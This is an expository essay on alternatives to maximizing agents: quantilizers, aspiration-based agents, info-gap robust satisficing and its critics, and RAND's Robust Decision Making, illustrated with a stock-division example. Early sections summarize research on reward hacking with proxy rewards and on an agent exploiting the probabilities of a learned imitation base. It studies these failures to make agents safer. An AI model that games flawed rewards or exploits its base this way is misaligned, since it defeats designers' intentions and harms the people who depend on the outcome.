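The bound is also harder to rely on when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely, so the disaster can become a thousand times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the factor at ten, but there may be too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a method for certain sequences of decisions, and the method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

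### When the base is learned

In practice, the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting how far an agent can depart from its base can be much less reassuring when the base is such a model.

They consider an ideal learner that weighs every computable explanation of how people behave and favors simple ones by halving an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. One explanation is that people will behave as they always have until some unprecedented event, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. Nothing in the training data counts against this. If its program is 10 bits longer than the correct explanation's, the learner gives it about a thousandth of the weight. The base in the last table also took everything about one time in a thousand, although here no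 person has ever done such a thing.

A single decision with q = 0.1 makes an action at most ten times as likely, which is equivalent to 3.3 bits. A program that can plan how to get the most reward would surely need far more than 10 extra bits, so one such decision would probably be safe. But bits add up over an agent's lifetime, and after 100 such decisions the total is 332 bits, which might be enough for such a program.

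More training data makes simple events that have never happened harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe limit rises extremely slowly as data is added. They also trained an agent with a penalty for departing from a real language model, and the agent exploited the probability that the model still gave to simple behavior. The result was bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose a base model that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the person would do. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, so nobody has yet tested it.

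Other recent work measures the distance between an agent and its base differently. Small changes in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations, so *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often the agent and the base end up in each situation. If a flawed reward is correlated with the true one in the situations that the base reaches, optimizing the flawed reward with a suitable penalty for departing from the base provably improves the true reward. The method also improved true performance in every environment tested. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the agent against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, which amounts to applying maximin to the designers' possible intentions.

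### Aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer still favors high-scoring actions, within limits set by its base distribution. Heitzig's group designs agents that aim for a target instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities without combining them into a single score or assuming that more of any of them is better. Its *aspiration* is a region of acceptable average totals. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

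The agent starts by finding a few reference plans, one more than the number of quantities. It chooses them so that mixtures of the plans can achieve an average inside the target region. In the stock example, where the quantities are x and y, three reference plans could be to put everything into x, to put everything into y, and to take nothing. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, using any criterion its designers like, and one or more others that would pull the average back toward each reference plan.
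2. For each candidate, it works out a new target that it could still reach after taking that action, by shifting the current target and shrinking it if necessary.
3. It chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the average of the new targets inside the current one. It makes the freely chosen action as likely as this allows.
4. After acting, it sees what happened, sets a target for the new situation and starts again.

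Suppose the target is an average of 20 to 25 units each of x and y. An agent that favors the division (30, 20, 50) can choose it five times out of six and choose (0, 40, 60) otherwise. The average is then 25 units of x and 23⅓ of y.

Dima and colleagues prove that if the target is achievable at the start, the agent's average totals will fall within it. In the stock example, this protects z because the agent takes at most 50 units on average and so leaves at least 50 on average. The protection comes from the upper limits, as it did with set-points. If the target were only "at least 20 of each," (50, 50, 0) would qualify.

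The guarantee covers only averages, so this agent, like a set-point agent judged on its average outcome, can still alternate between extremes. It could choose (100, 0, 0) a fifth of the time, (0, 100, 0) a fifth of the time, and (0, 0, 100) the rest of the time. People would value its average division, (20, 20, 60), at 16.7, but they value every division it actually produces at 10. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that make the total less variable.

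The free choice in the first step leaves room for other safety criteria. The agent could favor actions that keep it close to some default behavior, much as a quantilizer does. It could also avoid situations where it would be able to throw its surroundings into disorder, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Dima and colleagues warn against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the dangers of maximizing. They prefer that the agent choose somewhat randomly, favoring safer actions.

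They add that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful precaution, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But harmful actions can also be common among the adequate ones. Of the 1,891 whole-unit divisions with at least 20 units each of x and y, 565 leave everyone else with fewer than the 10 units they need to survive. An agent that picked one of the 1,891 at random would cause a catastrophe about 30% of the time.

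The algorithm also needs a model of the world that lists every possible situation and the probability of moving from one to another, and it assumes that the agent never returns to an earlier situation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which is practical for a small problem but not for anything like the real world. Dima and colleagues think an agent could instead learn the reference plans by trial and error, and their preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that this works.

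## How info-gap theory ranks decisions

A satisficer can use info-gap theory to choose among the options that meet its thresholds. It prefers the option that would still be good enough if the satisficer's estimates were badly wrong. Yakov Ben-Haim developed the theory from earlier work on the reliability of mechanical systems. The Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists later applications in fields including biological conservation, medicine, finance and homeland security.

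### The parts of an info-gap analysis

An info-gap is the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, builds the analysis of a decision from three parts:

- An *info-gap model* describes the uncertainty. It consists of a best estimate and a family of sets of possibilities that widen around it.
- A reward function R(d, u) gives the result of decision d if the uncertain quantity turns out to be u.
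- A threshold c, the critical reward, is the lowest acceptable result.

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) gives an example in which the best estimate is that the sea will rise by 1 centimeter per decade, but nobody knows how wrong that estimate is. An info-gap model of this problem could let the set U(α) contain every rate within α centimeters per decade of the estimate. U(0) contains only the estimate, U(0.5) runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and U(2) runs from a fall of 1 centimeter to a rise of 3. Each set contains all the smaller ones. The number α is the *horizon of uncertainty*. It usually has no upper limit, so the model doesn't include a worst case.

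Planners who use such a model don't claim to know which rates are likely. They don't even treat all the rates as equally likely, since that would itself be a probability distribution (Ben-Haim 2010). The uncertain quantity can also be a curve, such as the demand for a product at each price, or a poorly estimated probability distribution.

The robustness of decision d is

α̂(d, c) = the largest α for which R(d, u) ≥ c for every u in U(α).

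To find a decision's robustness, an analyst starts at the best estimate and widens the set of possibilities until it includes one in which the decision falls short of the threshold. A decision that misses the threshold even on the best estimate has a robustness of 0. The robust satisficer picks the decision with the highest robustness. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the error in the estimate could be. Critics object that the rule is a version of maximin and tests only possibilities near the estimate.

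### Demanding more and tolerating less

Suppose a farmer is choosing between two kinds of seed. She estimates that a familiar seed will yield 5 tonnes per hectare, give or take 0.5, and that a new one will yield 7 tonnes, give or take 1.5. These margins are rough guides to the size of the error, not limits on it. For choices like this, Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, measures the horizon of uncertainty in multiples of the margin and derives

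robustness = (estimated yield − required yield) / margin,

or 0 if the estimate falls short of the requirement.

| Required yield (tonnes) | Robustness of familiar seed | Robustness of new seed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness falls as the farmer demands a higher yield, because fewer possibilities meet the threshold. It reaches 0 when she demands exactly the estimated yield, since any shortfall would then be a failure. This is true even of the option with the highest estimated yield, so an agent that counts on the best result its model predicts has no margin for error in the model.

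The familiar seed is more robust if the farmer needs 3 tonnes, even though its estimated yield is lower, but the new seed is more robust if she needs 5. On a graph, the curves for the two columns would cross at 4 tonnes. Curves cross like this when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. A farmer who maximized her estimated yield would plant the new seed however much she needed.

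Ben-Haim calls this kind of problem an *innovation dilemma*. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he rejects both "always try to improve" and "if it's working, don't fix it" as general advice, because the right choice depends on what outcome people need. In *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019), he adds that the dilemma can arise without new technology, for example from new attitudes toward the environment.

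A robust satisficer is therefore not always cautious. The farmer who needs 5 tonnes gambles on the new seed because the familiar one leaves her no room for error. In his work on economic policy, Ben-Haim notes that a small change in the threshold can make a very different policy preferable, and that the more robust policy is sometimes the more aggressive one.

Ben-Haim also uses crossing curves to explain a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people draw from the first urn when a black ball wins $1,000, and also when a white ball does. No single estimate of the second urn's contents makes both choices best. Suppose someone guesses that half the balls in the second urn are white, and considers this guess twice as uncertain as their sense of the odds in the first. When white wins, the second urn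 looks slightly better, but the first is more robust for anyone who requires less than about a 48% chance of winning. This is only a possible explanation, because a theorist can choose the extra uncertainty to fit what people do.

### Favorable surprises

Errors can also turn out well. The *opportuneness function* measures how wrong the estimate must be before a result much better than expected becomes possible. If w is the hoped-for windfall, then

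β̂(d, w) = the smallest α for which R(d, u) ≥ w for some u in U(α).

A low score is good because a small error could be enough to produce the windfall. For a windfall of 8 tonnes, the new seed scores 0.67 and the familiar seed scores 6. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) applies the function to pollution, computing the smallest error in the estimated flow of a contaminant at which a cleanup could meet its goal.

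Ben-Haim expects people who manage dangerous technologies to care mainly about robustness, but suggests that they use opportuneness to break ties. They might also give up a little robustness for a much better chance of benefiting from a surprise, since small changes to the most robust decision often reduce robustness very little.

### What a robust satisficer does with the stock

In the stock example, suppose each share may deliver more or less than the agent planned, by a fraction of up to α. The agent needs at least 20 units each of x and y to arrive. If it plans on 25 units of x, it can tolerate a shortfall of 20%. In general it can tolerate a shortfall of 1 − 20/x. When several requirements must all hold, the decision fails as soon as one of them does, so the overall robustness is the smallest of the separate ones:

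robustness = the smaller of 1 − 20/x and 1 − 20/y.

The last column below gives the value to people if everything arrives as planned.

| Division | Robustness | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 20, 0) | 0 | 13.4 |
| (20, 20, 60) | 0 | 16.7 |
| (25, 25, 50) | 0.2 | 17.1 |
| (40, 40, 20) | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| (50, 50, 0) | 0.6 | 14.1 |

Ranking by robustness produces some balance. The agent prefers (25, 25, 50) to (80, 20, 0), whereas the thresholds alone would allow either. But it can always make x and y a little safer by taking another unit from z, so it ends up at (50, 50, 0). The agent that maximized its probability of success in the last section took the whole stock for the same reason. Even with 1,000 units, the robust satisficer would choose (500, 500, 0), which has a robustness of 0.96, and more units would increase its robustness further.

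A robust satisficer is thus a maximizer whose single measure is robustness. Schwartz and colleagues accept that it still maximizes its confidence in a good enough outcome. Ben-Haim distinguishes satisficing from optimizing by the outcome the agent seeks rather than by the mathematics. But what the agent takes affects people who depend on z, and an agent that seeks only 20 units each of x and y leaves them nothing.

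Ranking by opportuneness does not help. If the agent hopes for a windfall of 60 units each of x and y, (50, 50, 0) needs a favorable error of only 20%, while (25, 25, 50) needs one of 140%.

Designers could require a robustness of only 0.2, which the theory allows because Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgment. The agent then needs to take only 25 units each of x and y, which leaves 50. But (50, 50, 0) also meets this requirement, so the agent again needs a further rule, such as taking as little as possible.

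The designers could instead add a requirement that at least 20 units of z arrive. The most robust division is then the equal split, with a robustness of 0.4, which is also the division that people value most. This match is partly luck, because the most robust plan divides the stock in proportion to the thresholds. If the requirement for z were only 10 units, the agent would choose (40, 40, 20), with a robustness of 0.5. If the designers forget a good, its threshold is 0 and it gets none of the stock.

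The result also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose it can count on getting whatever it takes, but may have overestimated the stock, and others get what remains. They need 10 units to survive. If the stock is smaller than 100 by a fraction α, they get 100(1 − α) − x − y, so this requirement has a robustness of

1 − (x + y + 10)/100.

Taking 33⅓ units each of x and y gives a robustness of 0.23, and taking 20 of each gives 0.5. The most robust choice is now to take only the 20 units of each that the agent needs. The same rule can therefore make an agent take everything, or as little as its thresholds allow, depending on which errors and whose needs the designers include.

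### Robust satisficing as a norm

Simon recommended satisficing to people who lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues go further, arguing that even an agent with unlimited capacity should satisfice robustly when meaningful probabilities are unavailable, because more thinking cannot make up for missing information.

Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. She could score each college on its biology program, music, social life and so on, weight the scores by importance, and add them up. But her scores are guesses, and at seventeen she may be wrong about what will matter to her. She also cannot predict whether she will get along with her roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. Any probabilities she attached to all this would mean little. Schwartz and colleagues think she would do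 better to ask which college would be satisfactory across the widest range of errors. A person saving for retirement could look for the investments that reach $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of those with the highest estimated return.

One objection is that such comparisons rely on hidden probabilities. To call one college more robust than another, the student seems to need some idea of how likely things are to go wrong at each. Schwartz and colleagues reply that she can instead compare how much could change before each college became unacceptable. Suppose Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one. Brown can lose a biologist and still be acceptable, and if it also has good programs in music and molecular biology, it can accommodate a change in her interests too.

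This reply works when one option survives everything the other survives, and more. It is less convincing when the options face different dangers. If professors leave Brown much more often than Swarthmore, Brown may not be the safer choice even though the student could afford to lose two of them there. The student cannot settle this without some idea of how often professors leave. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether robust satisficing owes its appeal to implicit probabilities.

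Another objection is that an agent could include confidence in its utility function and then maximize as usual. Schwartz and colleagues answer that confidence is an assessment made before the outcome, not part of it, and that people can't deposit it in a bank as they can cash. The enlarged utility function would also still rest on estimates, and the agent could again ask how wrong those might be. They don't think these doubts would continue forever, as long as the agent is willing at some point to judge what it does and doesn't know.

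They add that robustness can be useful even when probabilities are available. For example, several excellent colleges may look about equally good, with differences too small to matter given the uncertainty about how well any of them will suit the student. But the colleges may differ a great deal in how good they would be if things went wrong.

### When robustness is a good bet

A more robust decision isn't always more likely to succeed, but Ben-Haim has proved several *proxy theorems* that give conditions under which it is. When those conditions hold, an agent can maximize its chance of success by maximizing robustness, without knowing that chance.

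Ben-Haim illustrates the idea with a choice between keeping a current practice, whose result is known exactly, and adopting an uncertain innovation. Keeping the current practice is certain to succeed if it meets the need and certain to fail if it doesn't, in which case the innovation's chance of success can't be worse. Either way, the agent can pick the option with the better chance without assigning probabilities to the innovation.

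The stock example works similarly if the same fractional shortfall affects both x and y. The division (50, 50, 0) succeeds whenever the shortfall is at most 60%, and (25, 25, 50) succeeds whenever it is at most 20%. Whatever the probabilities are, (50, 50, 0) is at least as likely to succeed. Ben-Haim proves that greater robustness never means a lower chance of success if three conditions hold:

- The result depends on a single uncertain number.
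- The result always moves in the same direction as that number rises.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the uncertainty.

This strengthens the case for robust satisficing but not the case for moderation, because it gives the agent a sound reason to take the whole stock.

The farmer's choice doesn't meet the last condition, since the uncertainty depends on which seed she plants. Robustness still ranks the seeds by their probability of success if the two yields have distributions of the same shape after adjusting for her estimates and margins. Suppose both follow bell curves, with her estimates as the averages and her margins as the standard deviations. If she needs 4.5 tonnes, the new seed succeeds 95% of the time and the familiar one 84%. If she needs 3 tonnes, the new seed fails about 4 times in 1,000 and the familiar one about 3 times in 100,000. Robustness ranks the seeds correctly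 in both cases, and the farmer doesn't need to know the distributions' shape.

She does need accurate margins. If the new seed's true standard deviation is 3 tonnes instead of 1.5, its chance of yielding 4.5 tonnes is only 80%. The familiar seed is then the better bet, but her calculation still ranks the new one higher.

In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim (2011) gives a more general condition called *coherence*. It still requires a single uncertain number and a result that only rises or only falls as that number increases. Roughly, if a decision changes the true probabilities, the agent's sets of possibilities must change to compensate. Given some technical assumptions, robustness and the probability of success rank two decisions in the same order exactly when the sets and the probabilities are coherent.

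How could an agent know that its sets match probabilities it doesn't know? Ben-Haim answers that agents with coherent models survive more often, so learning or natural selection can favor such models even if the agents are unaware of it. In his lecture notes, he cites a preliminary survey of 34 studies of foraging animals, which suggests that many kinds of animals satisfice robustly. But selection requires many similar decisions with feedback, so it offers less reassurance about new technologies or one-time choices, where people are most likely to lack probabilities.

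The theorems often fail when an agent must satisfy conflicting requirements. Suppose a central bank wants inflation to stay within 1 percentage point of its target. It expects policy A to hit the target exactly, with a margin of error of 1 point, and policy B to overshoot by 0.5 points, with a margin of 0.55. Policy A has a robustness of 1 and policy B has 0.91. But if the errors follow bell curves with these margins as standard deviations, policy A succeeds 68% of the time and policy B 82%. Policy A's robustness depends only on the distance to the nearest failure, even though inflation could miss on either side. Ben-Haim advises policymakers to decide which direction of error matters more and use the robustness for that side alone.

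The requirements for x, y and z also conflict, because making one share safer means taking units from another. If at least 20 units of each must arrive, the equal split is the most robust division, but it need not be the most likely to succeed. Suppose x can lose up to 60% of its planned amount, while y and z never lose more than 10%. Then (50, 25, 25) always delivers enough of all three, although its robustness is only 0.2. The equal split, with a robustness of 0.4, fails whenever x loses more than 40%.

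## The dispute over info-gap theory

In his 2006 book on info-gap theory, Ben-Haim called the theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty." The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, its most persistent critic, argued instead in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that it is a version of maximin, the rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. He also argued that the theory fails to deal with severe uncertainty, because it tests only possibilities near the best estimate.

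### The maximin theorem

Decision theorists often describe maximin as a game. The agent moves first, and an opponent called Nature then picks whichever possibility is worst for the agent. To turn a robustness calculation into such a game, Sniedovich lets the agent choose a decision d and a horizon of uncertainty α together. Nature then picks any u in the set U(α), and the agent's payoff is

α if R(d, u) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

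The agent gets α if d meets the threshold everywhere in U(α). Otherwise, Nature picks a point where d fails, and the agent gets 0. The best horizon for a given decision is therefore the largest at which it never fails, which is the decision's robustness. An agent that plays this game by maximin always picks the most robust decision.

The farmer in the last section expected 5 tonnes from a familiar seed, give or take 0.5, and 7 tonnes from a new one, give or take 1.5. Suppose she needs 4.5 tonnes. If she chooses the new seed and a horizon of 1.67, the lowest yield Nature can pick is 4.5 tonnes, so her payoff is 1.67. If she chooses the new seed and a horizon of 2, Nature picks a yield of 4 tonnes and her payoff is 0. With the familiar seed, the highest payoff she can get is 1.

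Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, accepts that the two rules are closely related but points out that they can lead to different choices. He means a more ordinary use of maximin, in which the agent estimates how large the errors could be and picks the decision with the best worst case. If the farmer thinks errors could reach three times her margins, the familiar seed might yield as little as 3.5 tonnes and the new one as little as 2.5, so maximin favors the familiar seed. But neither seed guarantees the 4.5 tonnes she needs, and the new one yields that much over a wider range of errors, so a robust satisficer plants the new one. If she had no idea how large the errors could be, she couldn't use maximin this way.

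An observer could describe her as using maximin by supposing that she expects errors of up to 1.67 margins. With errors that large, the worst yield is 4.5 tonnes for the new seed and 4.17 for the other, so maximin picks the new seed. Ben-Haim grants that an observer can always do this, and can also describe maximin choices as robust satisficing. But he argues that the farmer herself should not change her beliefs about the errors just to make the worst case acceptable.

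Sniedovich had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008). He objected that the comparison used a form of maximin with a fixed horizon and no threshold, although Wald's rule requires neither restriction. He likened this to trying to prove that Australia has no kangaroos by searching only downtown Melbourne.

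The theorem is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically different from what came before. It shows much less about how a robust satisficer behaves, because Wald's framework is so flexible that maximizing any known score is also an instance of it, with only one possibility for Nature to pick. The payoff in Sniedovich's game is a horizon, while the farmer's payoff in ordinary maximin is a yield in tonnes, so an agent can choose differently in the two games.

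Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, showed that robust satisficing agrees with maximin at a fixed horizon if the threshold equals the best result that any decision can guarantee at that horizon, and if this guaranteed result gets worse as soon as the horizon widens.

When one of these conditions fails, either rule can seem unreasonable. Suppose one plan loses nothing if errors stay below 1, and another loses nothing if they stay below 2. At a horizon of 1, maximin ranks the plans equally, while a robust satisficer who cannot accept any loss sensibly chooses the second. Suppose instead that the first plan has the smaller worst loss at every horizon, but both plans' worst losses jump past the acceptable limit when errors exceed 1. Both plans have a robustness of 1, so the robust satisficer ranks them equally despite the first plan's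 smaller worst losses.

Troffaes and Gosling's main example is a customs inspection of 250 animals. Nobody knows how likely each animal is to be infected, and letting a disease through costs 10 million units. If officials accept an expected cost of up to 3 million, the most robust plan is to test 10 animals, which keeps the cost acceptable as long as each animal's chance of infection is below about 0.15%. The most robust plan is to test 2 animals if they accept only 0.5 million, and 13 if they accept 4 million. Accepting a higher cost leads to more testing because the officials can then guard against higher rates of infection, so an agent that is easier to satisfy may do more.

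### Describing a satisficer as an optimizer

Sniedovich makes a similar argument about satisficing in general. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, he takes any list of requirements and gives each option a score of 1 if it meets them all and 0 if it doesn't. If at least one option meets them all, the options that do are exactly those with the highest score. He concludes that the debate is about style, and that people should ask what to satisfice and what to optimize.

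In the stock example, every division with at least 20 units each of x and y scores 1, so the agent behaves the same whether or not it is called an optimizer. A robust satisficer, by contrast, searches for a maximum among the acceptable options.

Sniedovich also rejects the claim, which he finds throughout the info-gap literature, that optimal decisions are not robust. In his example, an agent chooses x and receives 2ux − x², where u is between 0 and 1 and the best guess is 0.5. On that guess, the best choice is x = 0.5, which yields 0.25. But if the agent must never lose anything, it has to choose x = 0, because any other choice loses when u is 0. Sniedovich argues that the two choices solve different problems, so the example doesn't show that satisficing is better than optimizing, and that an agent that cares about robustness can optimize for it. This is fair, but designers still have to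 decide which problem to give the agent.

### Searching near the estimate

The analyst stops widening the set of possibilities at the first failure, so nothing farther out can affect a decision's robustness. Sniedovich proves that the highest robustness does not depend on how large the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends slightly past the point where the analysis stops. He later called the unexamined part of the range "No Man's Land."

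His example is an investor who splits one unit of money between two assets. She estimates that a unit of the first will be worth 16 and a unit of the second 14, and she needs at least 10. Errors in the two values count equally, so U(α) is a disc of radius α around the point (16, 14). If she puts a share d into the first asset, then

robustness = (16d + 14(1 − d) − 10) / √(d² + (1 − d)²).

The numerator is the amount by which she expects to exceed her requirement, and the denominator measures how sensitive the portfolio is to errors. Robustness reaches its maximum of 7.21 when d is 0.6. The analysis therefore covers a disc of radius 7.21, although the model allows values anywhere on an infinite plane.

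The most robust portfolio depends on the estimate. For an estimate of (20, 20), it is an even split, with a robustness of 14.14. As the estimate moves from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the share in the first asset rises from zero to 100 percent. Sniedovich asks why anyone should prefer the portfolio based on (16, 14) if that estimate is likely to be badly wrong.

Ben-Haim agrees that a new estimate usually changes the decision. He replies that the analyst asks how wrong the estimate can be before the decision fails, without assuming that it is correct. This is a good answer for moderate errors. If the true values are (20, 10), the 60–40 portfolio is worth 16, well above 10, even though the investor would have chosen differently had she started from those values.

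Distant possibilities are a more serious problem. Suppose engineers estimate that the next earthquake will shake the ground three times a second. Building A stands if the frequency is between 2 and 4 and collapses otherwise. Building B stands at every frequency except those between 3.5 and 3.6. A's robustness is 1 and B's is 0.5, so a robust satisficer chooses A. That may be right if the estimate is good, but if it is a wild guess, B is surely the better building.

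Ben-Haim denies that his analysis is local, because the sets in an info-gap model usually grow without limit and nobody assumes any particular size of error. Both statements are true, but neither resolves the problem with building B. The sets eventually include frequencies of 5 and 10, but the engineers stop widening them for B at 3.5, so B's survival at higher frequencies never counts in its favor.

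Stopping at the first failure does no harm when larger errors in the harmful direction only make things worse. If one shortfall leaves the farmer with too little, any larger shortfall does too. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, accepts that robustness can track the likelihood of success in simple cases like this. He also quotes a 2009 doctoral thesis by Lior Davidovitch, written in Ben-Haim's department at the Technion. Davidovitch expected strong proxy theorems, which link robustness to the probability of success, to be "very rare" when several quantities are uncertain.

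Sniedovich argues that uncertainty isn't severe if an estimate is good enough to justify searching around it, and that under severe uncertainty the truth is no more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else. This leaves out a common situation in which robustness is useful, where people have an estimate that carries some information but don't know how large its error is. But Ben-Haim also recommends the theory when the best models and data are highly uncertain, and there is no special reason to search around an estimate that is a wild guess.

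In *Review 2-2022* (2022), Sniedovich notes that engineers and mathematicians were already using info-gap's measure of robustness by the 1960s, under the name "radius of stability." They used it to find how far they could disturb a system from a given state before it broke down. For severe uncertainty, he wants analysts to examine the whole range of possibilities, or a representative sample of it, as in robust optimization.

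Maximin cannot rank portfolios on the investor's infinite plane until someone sets limits, because every portfolio's worst case is an unlimited loss. Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know enough to set them. Even if each asset must be worth between 0 and 40, every portfolio's worst case is 0, so they all tie. The investor could instead compare portfolios by the share of the possible combinations of values at which each meets her requirement. That share is 87.5% for an even split and 87.0% for the 60–40 portfolio, so in this case the local analysis does almost as well.

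### What counts as an equal error

To widen a set of possibilities, an analyst has to decide which errors in different quantities count as equally large. The investor treated an error of 1 in the first asset's value as equal to an error of 1 in the second's. With the same estimates and requirement, the most robust share to put in the first asset falls from 60% to 27% if she considers its value twice as uncertain as the second's, and rises to 86% if she considers the second's value twice as uncertain as the first's.

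The choice of scale also affects how much an agent leaves for others. Suppose at least 20 units each of x and y, and 10 units of z, must arrive. One common approach is to measure each error as a fraction of the estimate, as *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions* does for planning drone flights. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Errors that count as equal | Most robust division | Value to people |
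|---|---|---|
| The same fraction of each share | (40, 40, 20) | 17.1 |
| The same number of units from each share | (36.7, 36.7, 26.7) | 17.3 |
| The same fraction of x and y, and a tenth of that fraction of z | (44.7, 44.7, 10.6) | 16.6 |

In the last row, the designers believe that deliveries to others are especially reliable. The agent then leaves others barely more than they need, so others won't have enough if the designers are wrong.

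In *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024) call the scale a "contextual judgment of error, not a maximum possible error." Their example is a medical test that gives the right result for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. If 15% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has a 61% chance of being sick. But the 15% is uncertain, with a rough margin of 5 percentage points.

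Suppose doctors can tolerate an error of 30 percentage points in the chance they report. The figure of 61% then has a robustness of about 2.0 margins, while 46% has about 2.2, so 46% is more robust even though it looks less accurate. The higher figure fails if less than about 5% of people have the disease, and the lower one fails if more than about 26% do. Early in an epidemic, doctors might worry more about having underestimated how common the disease is. If they double the margin for errors in that direction, the robustness of 46% drops to 1.1 and 61% becomes the more robust figure. Although the method doesn't require a probability distribution, doctors still have to judge which errors to take more seriously.

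### The experience of ecologists

Ecologists have used info-gap theory to plan nature reserves and manage threatened species. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed this work and criticized the theory's sensitivity to initial estimates, its local analysis and its arbitrary ways of scaling errors. They also objected that ecologists brought in ideas of plausibility as they went along. Hayes and colleagues advised ecologists to weigh the theory's strengths and weaknesses rather than use it by default.

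The complaint about plausibility concerns how people use the robustness they have calculated. Suppose the farmer learns that the new seed can tolerate an error of 1.67 margins. She still has to decide whether that is enough. Ben-Haim calls this a value judgment, and it partly is, because it depends on how bad a failed harvest would be. But it also depends on whether larger errors are plausible, and the theory is supposed to work without that information. *Second Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion of Info-Gap* quotes a 2011 report in which Hayes warned that analysts who chose the theory to avoid specifying probabilities might be disappointed for this reason.

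The ecologist Mark Burgman defended the theory in 2008. He argued that someone eventually has to buy the land for a reserve or build a fence, and that it helps to know how far off the estimates behind that decision could be. Sniedovich (2008) replies in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* that ecologists had claimed much more. Burgman himself had co-written papers that recommended the theory for finding robust decisions under severe uncertainty. The published papers support Sniedovich on this point, but Burgman's narrower use of the theory is still reasonable. Troffaes and Gosling likewise find robustness curves useful for showing how much uncertainty people can tolerate at a given cost, even if they make the final choice by another rule.

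The dispute is unresolved. In a 2019 handbook on deep uncertainty, Ben-Haim again presented info-gap theory as a way to make decisions without knowing the worst case. In response, Sniedovich revived his campaign and repeated in 2022 that the theory is a form of maximin and unsuitable for deep uncertainty. In their article on medical tests, Ben-Haim and Dacso still maintain that the analyst need not know a worst case, because the family of sets is unbounded even though each set is bounded.

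### Errors that nobody put in the model

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain numbers within a model. They usually ignored the possibility that the model had the wrong structure, or that some of its numbers depended on one another. This may be the most important finding for anyone hoping to make an agent moderate. Ben-Haim suggests that info-gap analysis can help people think about "unknown unknowns," but widening the horizon only allows larger errors in what the analyst has already listed, and doesn't add any good the analyst forgot.

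An agent that needs 20 units each of x and y can consider losing 10%, 50% or 90% of each share. It doesn't count an empty z as a failure at any of these horizons. A global analysis of every possible combination of losses in x and y wouldn't help either. The division (50, 50, 0) would still succeed in more combinations than any other, because the agent guards only against shortages in its own supplies.

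## Robust satisficing over many probabilities and many values

An info-gap analysis starts from a single best estimate and stops at the first failure. Other kinds of robust satisficing cover the whole range of possibilities, as Sniedovich wanted. If the engineers in the earthquake example check every frequency from 0 to 10, building B, which collapses only in a narrow band, survives at 99% of them, and building A survives at 20%. But the engineers have to choose where the range ends, and these percentages mean little unless every part of the range deserves equal weight.

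### Testing policies in many possible futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making around 2000, mainly for long-term policy. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, without treating any run as a forecast. They record how each policy performs and look for the conditions that make it fail. Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, calls a policy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures.

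*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert 2000), an early application, compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and a combination of the two as ways for governments to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Economic theory favors the tax unless markets fail in some way. But early adopters can make a technology cheaper for everyone else and show others how well it works. A subsidy could speed this up, though nobody knew how large these benefits would be.

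The model simulates energy users who choose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The users differ in their preferences and learn from others who have tried a technology. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but returns to $100 if the world economy shrinks. The subsidy ends once low-emission technology has half the market, or after 15 years if it still has less than a fifth.

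The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them very uncertain. Robalino and Lempert gave the uncertain ones plausible ranges and searched for combinations that matched the energy use and emissions of 1995 without letting new technologies spread implausibly fast. They found 1,611 such combinations, but the projected emissions ranged from about 1 billion to over 30 billion tons of carbon a year during the following century.

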